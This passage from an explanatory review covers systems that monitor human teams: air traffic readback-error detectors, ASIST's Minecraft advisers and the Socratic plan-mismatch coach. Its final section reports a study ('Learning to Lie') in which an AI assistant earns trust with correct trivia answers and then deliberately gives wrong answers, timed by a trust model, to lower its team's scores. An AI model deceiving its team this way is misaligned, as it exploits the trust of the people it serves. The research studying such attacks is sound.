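This simple version classified 85 to 90 per cent of relevant cases correctly, but accuracy is again misleading because errors are rare. Helmke and colleagues calculate that if 2 per cent of exchanges contain an error, 85 per cent accuracy could mean that 88 per cent of alarms are false. The project therefore added rules for conversations in which the controller corrects a mistake or the pilot asks a question. Under the design, a yellow warning would appear as soon as the system detected a possible error, and would turn red only if the controller didn't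 correct the error within a few seconds.

### Written rules and learned detection

The comparison just described follows rules written by people. The project also trained a neural network to detect errors directly from the text of an instruction and its readback. The network classifies each readback as correct or as containing one of eight types of error, and marks the words that support the classification.

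Real readback errors were too rare to train the system, so the researchers generated examples from 37,441 transcribed transmissions. Software replaced callsigns, altitudes and other details with new values, and created each error by changing one value in the pilot's reply. This produced 129,000 pairs of instructions and readbacks, 79,000 of them with errors.

On artificial pairs held back from training, the network caught 98 per cent of errors, and only 1.6 per cent of its alarms were false. On real recordings it caught 43 per cent, and 78 per cent of its alarms were false. The detection rate was lower on real recordings because the researchers had trained the network to find wrong values, but about half of the real errors were missing readbacks.

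The share of alarms that were false rose partly because errors were much rarer in the real conversations. About 61 per cent of the artificial pairs contained an error, compared with roughly 4 per cent of the real conversations. The artificial results imply a false positive rate of about 2.5 per cent, assuming the test set had the same mix of pairs as the whole collection. If the network had kept the same detection and false positive rates on the real recordings, about 39 per cent of its alarms would have been false. The rest of the increase reflects worse performance on real speech.

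The rules drew on expert knowledge, but people had to keep adding to them. For example, Icelandic controllers say "on conversion" when a speed change should take effect only after the aircraft switches from one measure of speed to another, perhaps 20 minutes later. The developers changed the software to handle this condition only after controllers used the phrase in trials.

Adapting a neural network to a new airport takes less programming than adapting a rule-based system, but it requires local data. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* estimates that annotating one hour of air traffic speech takes eight hours or more. Helmke and colleagues expect a rule-based system to be easier to certify, because an inspector can examine its code. The neural network they tried for translating speech into commands sometimes produced nonsense even for straightforward instructions.

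In the combined system, the rules search for errors first, and the network then confirms or rejects their alarms for wrong readbacks. This removed 18 false alarms and one correct detection compared with the rules alone.

### One result, three percentages

The main test used 7.7 hours of speech, with silences removed, recorded in Iceland between July and September 2020. It included about 40 controllers and 6,720 transmissions, which the researchers grouped into 2,200 conversations. They used software to find possible readback errors, then checked them by hand and confirmed 87.

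The table shows how each version performed. In the first two rows, the rule-based system used information that people had checked, so that its own mistakes could be separated from those made in earlier steps.

The false positive rate in the last column is the number of false alarms divided by the 2,200 correct readbacks that *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII* (Jameel and Helmke, 2023) reports for the test.

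| System | Errors caught, of 87 | False alarms | Detection rate | False alarm share | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, with hand-checked commands | 84 | 19 | 97% | 18% | 0.9% |
| Rules, with hand-checked transcripts | 82 | 113 | 94% | 58% | 5.1% |
| Rules, with recognised speech | 72 | 163 | 83% | 69% | 7.4% |
| Learned detector | 37 | 133 | 43% | 78% | 6.0% |
| Combined system | 71 | 145 | 82% | 67% | 6.6% |

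The combined system raised 216 alarms, 71 correct and 145 false. All three of its percentages come from these counts:

- detection rate = 71 / 87 = 82 per cent
- false alarm share = 145 / (145 + 71) = 67 per cent
- false positive rate = 145 / 2,200 = 6.6 per cent

The system caught about four in five known errors and raised no alarm for more than 93 per cent of correct readbacks, but two out of three alarms were false. On average, it raised one alarm for every two minutes of speech.

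Helmke and colleagues describe the 87 errors as part of the 2,200 conversations, which would make the false positive rate 6.9 per cent. More importantly, people judged only the candidates that software had found. The 87 exclude any errors this search missed, so the true detection rate may be lower than 82 per cent.

Errors were also more common in this test than in many of the earlier studies. If the combined system checked 10,000 readbacks and one in a hundred was wrong, it would catch about 82 of the 100 errors and raise about 652 false alarms on the other 9,900 readbacks. False alarms would then make up 652 of the 734 alarms, or 89 per cent. If one readback in sixteen was wrong, 55 per cent of the same system's alarms would be false.

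The table also shows where the false alarms came from. The rules raised only 19 when given hand-checked commands. The number rose to 113 when the system had to extract the commands itself from perfect transcripts, and to 163 when the transcripts came from speech recognition. Most of the false alarms would therefore have remained even with perfect speech recognition. In one difficult case, the controller told a flight to climb to flight level 390 and cross a waypoint at 08:38 or later. The system failed to extract the time restriction from the controller's words and misread how it applied in the pilot's reply.

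### Targets, trials and conflicting figures

The project had aimed to catch at least half of all readback errors with a "false alarm rate" of about 10 per cent. Helmke and colleagues use this term in their 2021 paper for the false alarm share. The combined system comfortably met the first target but missed the second, raising 145 false alarms and 71 correct ones. With that many correct alarms, it could have raised only seven false ones and stayed within 10 per cent.

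The same paper had shown how demanding the target was. A mistake in extracting either the controller's command or the pilot's can produce a false mismatch. If the two error rates are *E*c and *E*p, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is:

*E* = *E*c + *E*p − *E*c*E*p

The researchers calculated that if 2 per cent of readbacks were wrong, *E* would have to be about 0.2 per cent or lower to keep false alarms under 10 per cent of all alarms. They also found that missing some commands mattered much less than extracting them wrongly. In the Icelandic recordings, the extraction error rates were 4.3 per cent for controllers and 9.7 per cent for pilots, or 13.6 per cent combined. Not every extraction error caused a false alarm, but the system was still far from accurate enough.

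A smaller trial appeared much more successful. Over two days in May 2022, six Icelandic controllers acted out 76 exchanges based on prepared cases, playing both controller and pilot. The 2022 paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 11 per cent. The detailed results and conclusion give 82 and 13 per cent, which match the counts of 42 errors caught and six false alarms.

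This trial contained 51 errors and only 25 correct readbacks, so the system could raise few false alarms. Its false positive rate was higher than on the recordings.

| Measure for the combined system | Recordings | Six-controller trial |
|---|---|---|
| Errors / correct readbacks | 87 / 2,200 | 51 / 25 |
| Errors caught / false alarms | 71 / 145 | 42 / 6 |
| Detection rate | 82% | 82% |
| False positive rate | 6.6% | 24% |
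| False alarm share | 67% | 13% |
| False alarm share at 1 error in 100 | 89% | 97% |

The system raised false alarms on six of 25 correct readbacks. This is a small sample, so the true false positive rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 45 per cent. The controllers had also chosen from deliberately challenging cases. But the trial provides no evidence that the system had become less prone to false alarms. The share of its alarms that were false was low mainly because two-thirds of the readbacks were wrong.

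Summaries for a wider audience give different figures. CORDIS's *Better automatic speech recognition for safer air traffic control* reports more than 80 per cent detection and a false alarm rate below 20 per cent. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European air traffic research partnership that funded the project, reports more than 66 per cent and below 50 per cent. Both mention five controllers as well as real-life data, and neither defines the false alarm rate. The CORDIS figures fit the controller trial, but the SESAR figures don't closely match either published test. The final project summary gives the less favourable result, 82 per cent detection with 67 per cent false alarms on the recordings. That false alarm rate, which uses the project's own definition, is above the limits given in both summaries.

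### Which deviations deserve an alarm

In these tests, an alarm is false if the readback followed the rules, but controllers don't necessarily need every correct alarm. Pilots often depart from standard phraseology without causing confusion. In the recordings from three air navigation services that the project examined in 2021, pilots left out the unit in 26 to 42 per cent of transmissions. The project had agreed with the international controllers' federation to mark a missing unit as an error, but found that this would produce at least one alarm a minute. The later rule-based checker accepted the omission.

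Controllers at Kennedy airport were similarly tolerant. In 150 conversations with ground controllers, Chen and colleagues found three in which the controller asked for a correction because the readback differed from the instruction. Controllers let pilots repeat instructions in a different order and leave out "left" or "right" when reading back a taxi route. They accepted "See ya" as acknowledgment of a frequency change, but corrected pilots who read back the wrong frequency. Chen and colleagues proposed alerting only when a difference was objectively unsafe and went beyond what controllers tolerate and pilots customarily say.

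Chen and colleagues estimated that US towers had one runway incursion (an aircraft on a runway without permission) for every 163,000 readback errors that controllers left uncorrected. The estimate is a rough extrapolation from average error rates and six years of incident data, but it suggests that catching more errors of every kind would be an inefficient way to prevent incursions.

It also complicates Jameel and Helmke's comparison of the system's 82 per cent detection rate with a human rate of 40 to 60 per cent. The human figures come from other studies, and some of the errors controllers left uncorrected may not have needed correction. The comparison leaves out the system's false alarms.

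Helmke and colleagues distinguish three kinds of readback: one that breaks the rules, one that the controller should know about, and one that the controller should raise with the pilot. A pilot who repeats the wrong frequency may find the right one or call back, and a controller may accept a small difference in speed. A wrong flight level or turn direction can require immediate action. The project measured only whether readbacks followed the rules, but some later checkers based on language models also weigh errors by their consequences.

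Helmke argues in *Readback error detection assistant to increase ATM safety and reducing ATCo's workload* that laboratory tests cannot determine which errors deserve a controller's attention, because real errors are rare and data from operations rooms is needed. The project connected a prototype to live voice and radar data in Reykjavik in June 2022. Its final summary recommends finding out what helps controllers before trying to reduce the false alarm rate. It proposes using the system in the meantime to select past conversations for experts to review, since a false alarm would then take up some of a reviewer's time but would not interrupt a controller.

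## Advisers that detect diverging plans and interrupt, 2019 to 2025

A readback checker can compare a pilot's reply with the controller's instruction, but a team can also fail because its members are following different plans, even when everything they say is true. For example, two people who have to lift a heavy box together might each walk to a different box. To detect this problem, a monitor has to infer each person's intention from their actions and then judge whether the two intentions are compatible.

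The ASIST programme, which supplied the search-and-rescue transcripts for the clustering studies, built a disagreement of this kind into an earlier version of its Minecraft game. *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes how players left numbered markers for each other. For two members of each team, marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victim here", while the third member's legend reversed the two meanings. A player could therefore mark an empty room correctly by their own legend and still lead a teammate to search it for a victim.

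### What the ASIST advisers could see and say

DARPA wanted programs that could infer the goals and beliefs of human partners, predict their needs and offer timely advice, as its programme manager explained in ASU News' *Testing human teammates in Minecraft* (2020). The effort involved 320 people from 31 organisations and ran from autumn 2019 to a planned end in summer 2024, according to slides by Freeman and colleagues. Six research groups each built an adviser.

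The study with the conflicting markers tested only the programs' inferences and predictions about the players. It involved 64 teams of three, and the researchers kept 24 missions out of the training data for the test. The six programs and a few human observers had to predict each team's final score, infer which map and which marker legend each player had, and predict whether a player would enter a room that a teammate with a different legend had marked. The programs generally did better than guessing, but the human observers beat them on all four tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the humans mainly used video and sound, while the programs used data logged by the game.

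The programs trailed the humans by more on the two tasks about conflicting markers than on the other two. They became better at identifying the legends as a mission went on, but not at identifying the maps. Players often ignored their maps, so their movements probably contained little evidence of which map they had. Any attempt to infer a plan from behaviour has the same difficulty when a belief doesn't change what someone does.

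In the next study the programs advised teams during their missions. Huang, Freeman and colleagues write in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3* that the advisers could give or withhold advice to improve motivation, coordination and scores. Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* that the advisers could observe every action and everything in each player's field of view. They also had survey results on players' gaming experience, sense of direction and ability to read emotions from people's eyes, but no advance information about where the victims were. They could send text messages to one player, two players or the whole team.

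The University of Southern California's adviser had much less information. It could not observe the game directly, had no model of the task, and relied on other programs' measures of such things as effort, trust and leadership. *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions through Decision-Theoretic Reasoning* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) lists the adviser's seven interventions. For example, it could congratulate a player for moving a victim, point out that someone had ignored a teammate's requests, or remind the team late in a mission to explore less. The researchers linked the measures to the interventions by hand, with what they call "significant guesswork".

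This design sometimes led the adviser to misread what players meant, because it treated markers as requests for help when players also used them to share information or as reminders to themselves. *Improving Teamwork through a Decision-Theoretic Coach in a Minecraft Search-and-Rescue Game* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) describes a mission in which the adviser suggested that somebody help Red with outstanding requests. When a teammate asked, Red didn't know of any. In another team, the same suggestion prompted Red to give a victim's type and location, and the teammate then treated the victim. In a third, Red realised that the supposed request was a marker left behind by accident, and the conversation prevented a misunderstanding.

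### Whether the advice helped

The third study's main question was whether teams with an AI or human adviser did better than teams with none, and the published evidence on it is thin and discouraging. Pynadath and colleagues report that, across all the experiments, teams with a human adviser did not perform significantly better than teams with no adviser, but they do not give the scores behind this comparison. The 13 teams with the researchers' own adviser had the lowest mission scores and were the least likely to complete tasks they had started. Those teams generally started with lower game skills, and their adviser intervened least often. They did have the best score for collective effort, higher than that of the teams with a human adviser.

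The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Each condition had about 14 teams. If team scores had a standard deviation of 150 points, similar to the spread Jalal-Kamali and colleagues found within their clusters, comparing two conditions would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 165 points. That is more than three-quarters of the gap between their best and worst clusters. An adviser could be well worth having with a much smaller effect. Nancy Cooke, who led Arizona State University's part of the programme, says in ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024) that team research is typically underpowered because it is hard to get participants together at the same time.

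Because there were so few teams, researchers have also looked at what happened just before and after each message. When the USC adviser pointed out that a player was ignoring requests, the problem became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions. If each mission had an even chance of improving, a result at least this good would occur about 12 per cent of the time. The adviser sent this message only after a player had left at least two requests unanswered, so some of the improvement might have occurred anyway. A related message, which suggested helping a player who had at least five outstanding requests, was followed by an improvement in only two of 20 missions.

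Jalal-Kamali and colleagues, who include two of the USC adviser's developers, examined whether teams moved to a better or worse cluster of talk after an intervention. After the USC adviser's 80 interventions, teams moved to a better cluster 26 times and a worse one 16 times, the best balance of any adviser. With the other five advisers, teams got worse about as often as they improved, or slightly more often. But the USC adviser also had more trials in the three lowest clusters than any other adviser, and teams near the bottom have more room to improve. Unadvised teams received no interventions, so this analysis cannot show how often teams would have improved without one.

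Williams and colleagues instead compared kinds of message across all six AI advisers. The table shows how each kind's share of the messages a team received correlated with the team's score in its second mission.

| Kind of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Telling Blue that a nearby victim can be moved | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Mission status | "There are 3 minutes left." | 6.5% | 0.25 |
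| Motivation | "Keep going! Do your best teamwork." | 30.2% | −0.24 |

Williams and colleagues conclude that factual messages helped and encouragement did harm. However, the correlations are weak, each accounting for 6 to 10 per cent of the variation in scores. They could also arise if advisers gave more encouragement to teams already struggling, or if the advisers that encouraged most happened to have weaker teams. Some of the encouragement was excessive. In 15 minutes, one team received "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times and "Great job adapting your behavior!" 11 times.

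Players often gave no sign of noticing the advice. They verbally acknowledged 14 of the USC adviser's 38 reminders about the phase of the mission and 8 of its 38 messages about requests or inactivity, but none of its congratulations. In surveys, players trusted human advisers much more than AI ones. They distrusted all the AI advisers, though they distrusted the USC adviser least.

ASIST's fourth study replaced the rescue with bomb disposal and used two new advisers, RITA and ATLAS. It was far larger, with 1,095 completed missions, but only 276 people took part, one of them 131 times. In *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork*, Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2025) used the study to examine how players rated their teams and advisers. A team's performance strongly influenced how its members rated their teamwork but had no significant effect on how they rated the adviser, so good ratings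 are weak evidence that an adviser helped.

### Inferring a plan from actions

The USC adviser was designed to improve teamwork without information about the task. Sangwon Seo, Vaibhav Unhelkar and colleagues instead gave their program a detailed model of the task and of how people perform it. *AI-Assisted Human Teamwork* (Seo, 2024) proposes a system that checks whether team members are "on the same page" and intervenes if they are not. It learns how teams behave from recordings of past attempts, so experts don't have to write all the rules. In *Socratic* (2025), Seo, Han and colleagues tested their most complete system, also called Socratic, with people. An earlier version of its method for choosing interventions had been tried only on teams of AI agents.

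The program starts with a list of possible plans, such as which box a person means to lift next. For each plan, it needs the probability that someone following it would take each available action in the current situation. When a person acts, the program uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every plan:

P(plan | action) = P(action | plan) × P(plan) / Σ P(action | plan′) × P(plan′)

The denominator sums over every plan on the list. A plan gains probability if it made the observed action likely and loses probability otherwise.

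Take two people, Ana and Ben, who must lift either the left or the right box together. Before they move, the program gives each box a probability of 50 per cent for each person. It assumes that someone heading for a box steps towards it 80 per cent of the time and the other way 20 per cent of the time, perhaps to get round an obstacle. Ana steps left. The probability that she wants the left box is now:

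0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

Ben steps right, so by the same calculation there is an 80 per cent probability that he wants the box on the right. Their plans differ if both guesses are correct or both are wrong, and the probability of that is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. If each takes another step in the same direction, the probability that each guess is correct rises to 94 per cent, and the probability that their plans differ rises to 89 per cent.

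Because people also change their minds, Socratic's model includes the probability of switching from one plan to another, which makes older evidence count for less. If Ana had a 10 per cent chance of switching before her second step, the program would assign her plan a probability of 92 per cent after that step instead of 94.

The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. The calculation treated Ana and Ben separately and gave each box an even chance, which made them as likely to disagree as to agree. A team that has just discussed its plan should disagree much less often. If the initial probability of a mismatch were 5 per cent, the same four steps would raise it to only 30 per cent. This is the problem of low prevalence again, and a program that ignored it would interrupt many teams whose members agreed.

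Some actions also reveal more than others about a person's plan. In one of Socratic's tasks, a person carrying a box is almost always going to the truck, while a person with empty hands could be going to any of three boxes. The program therefore has the least evidence when the team is choosing its next box, which is when a warning would save the most walking.

### When to interrupt

Different plans are not necessarily a problem. Two rescuers may do best by going to different sites, so Socratic does not look for disagreement as such. It estimates the score the team can expect if the members continue with the plans it has inferred, and the score it could expect with the best combination of plans. It interrupts if:

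expected score with the best plans − expected score with the inferred plans > *c* + *δ*

Here *c* is the penalty for an interruption and *δ* is an extra margin that prevents the program from interrupting for small gains. In Movers, the box-lifting task, each time step the team saves is worth one point. Seo and colleagues set the penalty at one step and the margin at five, so the program interrupts only if it estimates that a better plan would save more than six steps. If Ana and Ben would finish at step 72 with their current plans and at step 60 with the best ones, the gain is 12 steps and the program interrupts. If the gain is only five steps, it does not interrupt, even though their plans differ.

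In Flood, a rescue task where points are victims saved, the researchers set the cost at zero and the margin at 0.1. They reasoned that a short delay is justified if it helps save lives. The program therefore interrupts whenever it expects a better plan to save, on average, over 0.1 more victims. The researchers chose both margins by trying different values in simulated games.

The published rule uses the program's best guess about each person's plan without accounting for how likely that guess is to be right, which matters in borderline cases. Suppose a mismatch between Ana's and Ben's plans would waste eight steps. After one step each, the probability of a mismatch is 68 per cent, so correcting it would save an expected 0.68 × 8, or 5.4, steps, which is not enough to justify an interruption. After two steps each, the expected saving is 7.1 steps, which is enough. The published rule would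 treat the first guess as certain, count the full eight steps and interrupt at once. This would save a little time when the guess was right, but it would interrupt the team unnecessarily more often.

### Socratic's two experiments

In both experiments, one person worked with a software-controlled robot teammate. In Movers, they had 150 time steps to carry three heavy boxes to a truck, and each box took both of them to carry. In Flood, a police car and a fire truck had 30 steps to rescue seven victims at three sites. One vehicle could rescue the three victims spread across two of the sites, but both had to repair a bridge together to reach the four at the shopping mall. Each teammate saw only part of the map, and the two could not communicate.

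The first experiment collected training data. Forty people played each task four times, which gave 160 recordings per task. While playing, they labelled their intentions by clicking on the place they planned to go next, and afterwards they watched a replay and corrected any mistakes in the labels. Socratic learned from all the recorded movements but only 30 per cent of the labels, because labels would be expensive to collect in practice.

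Seo and colleagues checked what the model had learned by giving it one intended destination at a time and running it 1,000 times for each. It completed the intended part of the task within 20 steps in 79 per cent of runs for Movers and 58 per cent for Flood. The figure for the campsite in Flood was only 38 per cent. In most failed runs, the model completed no part of the task in time, rather than going to the wrong place. The test measures how well the model can imitate somebody who has a known plan, not how often the program correctly infers an unknown one.

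The second experiment compared 30 people who had the coach with 30 who did not. After one practice game without coaching, each person played three test games of each task. When Socratic interrupted, it paused the game, recommended a course of action and marked it with a red circle. Players had to click to continue but could ignore the advice.

| Result | Movers | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with coach (standard deviation) | 90.8 (8.4) | 6.1 (1.5) |
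| Average score without coach (standard deviation) | 78.6 (21.7) | 5.3 (1.7) |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Average number of interruptions | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Average rating of the coach, out of 5 | 3.81 | 3.28 |

The Movers score is 150 minus the finishing step, minus one point per interruption. Uncoached pairs therefore took about 71 steps on average, while coached pairs took about 59, counting each interruption as a step. Scores also varied much less with the coach, which suggests that the coach helped mainly by preventing very slow games. In Flood, coached pairs saved an average of 0.8 more victims out of seven.

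Seo and colleagues report that both differences are statistically significant, with *p* below 0.001 for Movers and below 0.01 for Flood. These values fit a calculation that counts 90 games in each group better than one that counts 30 people, but three games by the same person are not independent. A standard test using 30 people per group and the averages and spreads in the table gives a *p* value of about 0.007 for Movers and 0.06 for Flood. The Flood result in particular may therefore be less certain than it appears, while the benefit in Movers is still statistically significant.

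The reason Socratic helped is less clear. It could see the whole map, while each player saw only a part, and it recommended the best plan it could find. Players might have benefited from that information even when there was no mismatch to correct. Socratic also gave useful direction to pairs who had no way of talking. A third group that received the same kind of recommendation at random times could have separated the effect of good advice from the effect of detecting a mismatch. A fourth group, in which partners could message each other, could have shown whether Socratic offers anything that conversation does not.

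The second experiment also cannot provide a detection rate or a false positive rate. Players no longer clicked on their intended destinations, so nobody could check which interruptions followed a real mismatch. The improved scores show that the interruptions did more good than harm overall, but not how many were necessary.

Participants generally liked the coach. About 78 per cent of their responses to six statements about it were positive for Movers and 58 per cent for Flood. The exception was its timing in Flood, where positive responses did not outnumber negative ones, and one player complained that a late suggestion had wasted a few moves. Coached players scored higher than uncoached players but did not rate their team as significantly more fluent.

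### What the method requires

Socratic needs a model of the task that specifies the possible situations, the available actions and their likely effects, and a score for the outcome. A programmer can write such a model for a small game. Writing one is much harder for an emergency nobody has planned for, and for work such as designing a product or negotiating a contract, where the team may disagree about what counts as a good result.

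The list of plans must also be complete, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the plans on the list and gives none to a missing plan. If Ana walks left to fetch a trolley, the program in the example can only conclude that she wants the left box. The USC adviser made a similar mistake when it treated every marker as a request.

The program then needs recordings of people doing the same task, some with labels that show what they intended. In both of Socratic's tasks a plan was a place on the map, so players could label it with a click. Surgery is one of the uses that Seo and colleagues have in mind, but many surgical plans have no location. A surgeon who expects to take the patient off the heart-lung machine in five minutes may make the same movements as one who expects to do so in twenty. A hospital would also have to collect new recordings for each kind of operation, and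 perhaps again when the procedure changed.

Socratic received the position and action of both players directly from the game. Outside a simulation, cameras and other sensors would have to supply that information, and their errors would affect the estimates of people's plans. Larger teams require more computation because the program must consider combinations of plans. If each person has four possible plans, two people have 16 combinations and five people have 1,024.

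Finally, the method assumes that people act to carry out their plans. Hesitation and poor choices are not a problem, because the model learns from imperfect players. But a team member could deliberately mislead the program by taking the actions it associates with a cooperative plan before doing something else.

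## An AI assistant that misleads its human team, 2025

An AI team member can mislead the others just by choosing when to give a wrong answer. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues tested this with an assistant that helped people in a trivia game for ten rounds and then worked against them for fifteen. They posted the paper in March 2025 and presented a revised version in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Language models later searched the quiz recordings from this experiment for sabotage.

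The assistant sent no messages, so its only decision was whether to propose the correct answer or a wrong one.

### The game and its scoring

Seventy-five university students played in person, in 25 teams of three. At the start of each of the 25 rounds, the team chose an easy, medium or hard question. Harder questions earned higher scores, according to Paper Notes' *Learning to Lie*, an unofficial summary of the 2026 version. Each player answered alone and reported how confident they were. The players then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question in a text chat and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. Finally, the game revealed the correct answer and the team's score. The researchers told players to form their own opinion of the assistant but did not tell them that it would turn against them.

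The team scored the points held by the members who were right:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *c*ⱼ

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of points that player *i* gave to member *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if that member's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A team could therefore score well even if most of its members were wrong, provided it recognised the one who was right.

The paper prints the chat from the fourth round of one game. Players 1 and 3 had answered Berkshire, while Player 2 and the assistant had answered Hertfordshire. Only the assistant had been right in all three earlier rounds. Player 3 admitted to having no idea, then leaned towards Hertfordshire only because the assistant had chosen it. Player 1 also came to favour Hertfordshire.

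The paper doesn't give the points for this round, but suppose each player had 100 and divided them like this:

| | To Player 1 | To Player 2 | To Player 3 | To the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Player 1 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| From Player 2 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| From Player 3 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

If the answer was Hertfordshire, the team would score the 70 points given to Player 2 and the 130 given to the assistant, or 200 out of 300. If it was Berkshire, the team would score only the 100 points given to Players 1 and 3.

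Now suppose the answer was Berkshire and the assistant had proposed it. With the same division of points, the team would have scored 230, so the assistant's wrong answer lowered the team's score by 130 points. The real loss could be larger, because players see the assistant's answer before they divide their points, and a wrong answer can lead them to move points from a teammate who is right to one who is wrong.

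### An assistant worth trusting at first

During the first ten rounds the assistant was right 75 per cent of the time, far more often than the players. Musaffar and colleagues report that the players averaged 55 per cent accuracy on easy questions, 42 per cent on medium ones and 36 per cent on hard ones, which works out at about 42 per cent overall. Their table covers 375 rounds, as many as 15 teams would play, so it apparently leaves out ten of the 25 teams.

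Players who gave the assistant a large share of their points in this phase were usually making a good decision. According to the summary in Paper Notes, trust in the assistant rose during the honest rounds while trust in the best human player fell, which it treats as a bias towards automation. But an assistant with that record deserved more points than an average player, and perhaps more than the best one. Musaffar and colleagues also found that players gave the assistant more points on harder questions, which they describe as over-reliance. If the assistant was 75 per cent accurate on easy and hard questions alike, its advantage over the players was greatest on the hard ones, so the extra points were justified until the attack began.

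After round ten, the assistant used a model of how people's trust changes to choose when to give a wrong answer. Each wrong answer backed a mistake a teammate had already made, so it looked plausible. The assistant still gave some right answers, but it gave wrong ones on purpose in 69 per cent of these later rounds, or about ten of the fifteen for each team.

The researchers compared two trust models. One came from psychology and assumed that trust in a team member grows with each observed success and shrinks with each failure, and that people could react differently to an AI's record than to a person's. The other was a small neural network that had learned from earlier games how players divided their points. Twelve teams faced the psychological version and 13 faced the neural network version.

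Other researchers had already studied attacks that depend on trust, but with one person making decisions instead of a team. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2023), Lu, Li and colleagues found that attacks reduced trust in an AI most when they occurred on decisions people felt highly confident about. *How to Lie If You Must* (2025) describes an online experiment in which one person sends signals that another can accept or reject. It concludes that a sender can build trust with truthful signals and exploit it later.

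### How much the attack cost

Teams did worse after the attack began, but the evidence is much stronger for the learned version. The percentages in the table come from Paper Notes' summary of the conference paper. That summary gives the same *p* values as the 2025 text.

| | Learned trust model | Psychological trust model |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 13 | 12 |
| Fall in score | 24% | 15% |
| *p* value for the fall | below 0.01 | 0.12 |

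A *p* value of 0.12 means that a fall at least this large would occur about 12 per cent of the time if the psychological attack had no effect. With only 12 teams, the result doesn't show that this attack was harmless. It also only weakly supports the claim, in the abstracts of both versions of the paper, that both attacks can "effectively harm the human team". The difference between the two attacks was significant (*p* < 0.05).

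The main change between the versions is that the psychological model predicts trust more accurately. In the 2025 version, it predicted the division of points less accurately than assuming that everybody received an equal share. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) write in the conference abstract that it "does not lag too far behind" the learned model, and Paper Notes ranks it ahead of the equal-share assumption. The summary also gives a simpler formula for it, so the researchers appear to have revised the model. The numbers of teams and the *p* values did not change, so the better predictions don't add evidence that the psychological attack works on people.

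The researchers compared scores in the late rounds with those in the first ten, and no team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant. Tiredness or harder questions could therefore have caused the fall, though the published accuracies make this unlikely. Teams chose hard questions 47 per cent of the time in the early rounds and 49 per cent in the late ones, while average accuracy rose slightly, from about 42 to 45 per cent.

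It is less clear whether the timing of the wrong answers caused the damage or just their number. The researchers didn't test an assistant that gave as many wrong answers at random moments, but a rough calculation shows the effect it might have had. If the assistant was wrong whenever it attacked and right in the other late rounds, its accuracy fell from 75 to 31 per cent. A team that always split its points equally among the four members would have had about 50 per cent of its points on right answers before the attack and 41 per cent afterwards, a fall of about 18 per cent. If the team always gave the assistant 40 per cent of its points, the fall would be about 30 per cent.

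The observed falls of 15 and 24 per cent are in the same range, so much of the harm could have come from the assistant being wrong more often. The calculation is approximate, because the accuracies seem to come from 15 teams and the attack rate is an average over both versions. The best evidence that timing matters is that the learned attack did more harm than the psychological one, but this could also be because the learned version gave more wrong answers.

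### Whom the teams learned to distrust

Players responded to the assistant's mistakes by putting fewer points on its chosen answers over the rounds. The decline was clear under the learned attack (*p* below 0.001 for the trend) but weak under the psychological attack. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people came to distrust the assistant too late, after it had done significant harm.

The teams didn't learn which human teammate was most reliable. Points on the best player's answers rose slightly under one attack and fell slightly under the other, and the results for the worst player were similarly weak. This limited how much the teams could gain from distrusting the assistant, because points moved from it to a teammate earned something only if that teammate was right, and the average player was right less than half the time.

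This failure may have occurred because the players' accuracies were too similar to tell apart in 25 rounds, or because people are slow to revise their opinions of others. The assistant may also have damaged the best player's reputation by backing that player's mistakes. This last possibility is hard to check with the published measure, which counts the points placed on the answer a member chose. When the assistant and the best player chose the same answer, the same points counted for both.

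The researchers suggest two reasons why trust in the assistant changed faster than trust in people. Players may have started with high expectations from using systems such as ChatGPT, or they may have lost a lot of trust when the assistant missed an easy question. The second explanation would fit the finding by Lu and colleagues about decisions people feel sure of.

### Replaying the games with language models

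The researchers also had language models divide the points, to see whether the models would resist the attack better than people. They could replay the recorded games because the assistant had chosen its answers based on who had been right and wrong, so dividing the points differently would not have changed those answers. They hid the trivia questions because the models had probably seen the answers in training. For each round, a model received the members' answers, their past results and the players' chat.

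The test used four models that are now old: GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Over all 25 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than the human teams and the other three slightly lower. The attack significantly reduced the scores of all four, even though the models were warned that one or more teammates might be giving wrong answers on purpose and told to identify them. The people had received no such warning.

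In a test with GPT-4o-mini, the model scored notably higher when it could read the team's chat logs, but it scored about the same with the full history of results as with only the past three rounds. The chat contains evidence that is missing from a record of right and wrong answers. In the Berkshire round, for example, a model could read that Player 3 had no idea and was following the assistant, which is a sign that a monitor should not count their matching answers as two independent opinions.

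The scores of the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, fell the most under attack. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Musaffar and colleagues suggest that an early mistake may grow as the reasoning continues, though they did not test this. They caution that the reasoning models' drops look larger mainly because these models started from higher scores than the other models and the people.

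The higher starting point alone cannot explain o3-mini's results. It scored higher than people before the attack but slightly lower over the whole game, so it must have done worse than they did during the attack. This result comes from one model on one set of recordings, and it doesn't show that reasoning in general makes a model easier to mislead.

### Beyond a quiz with student teams

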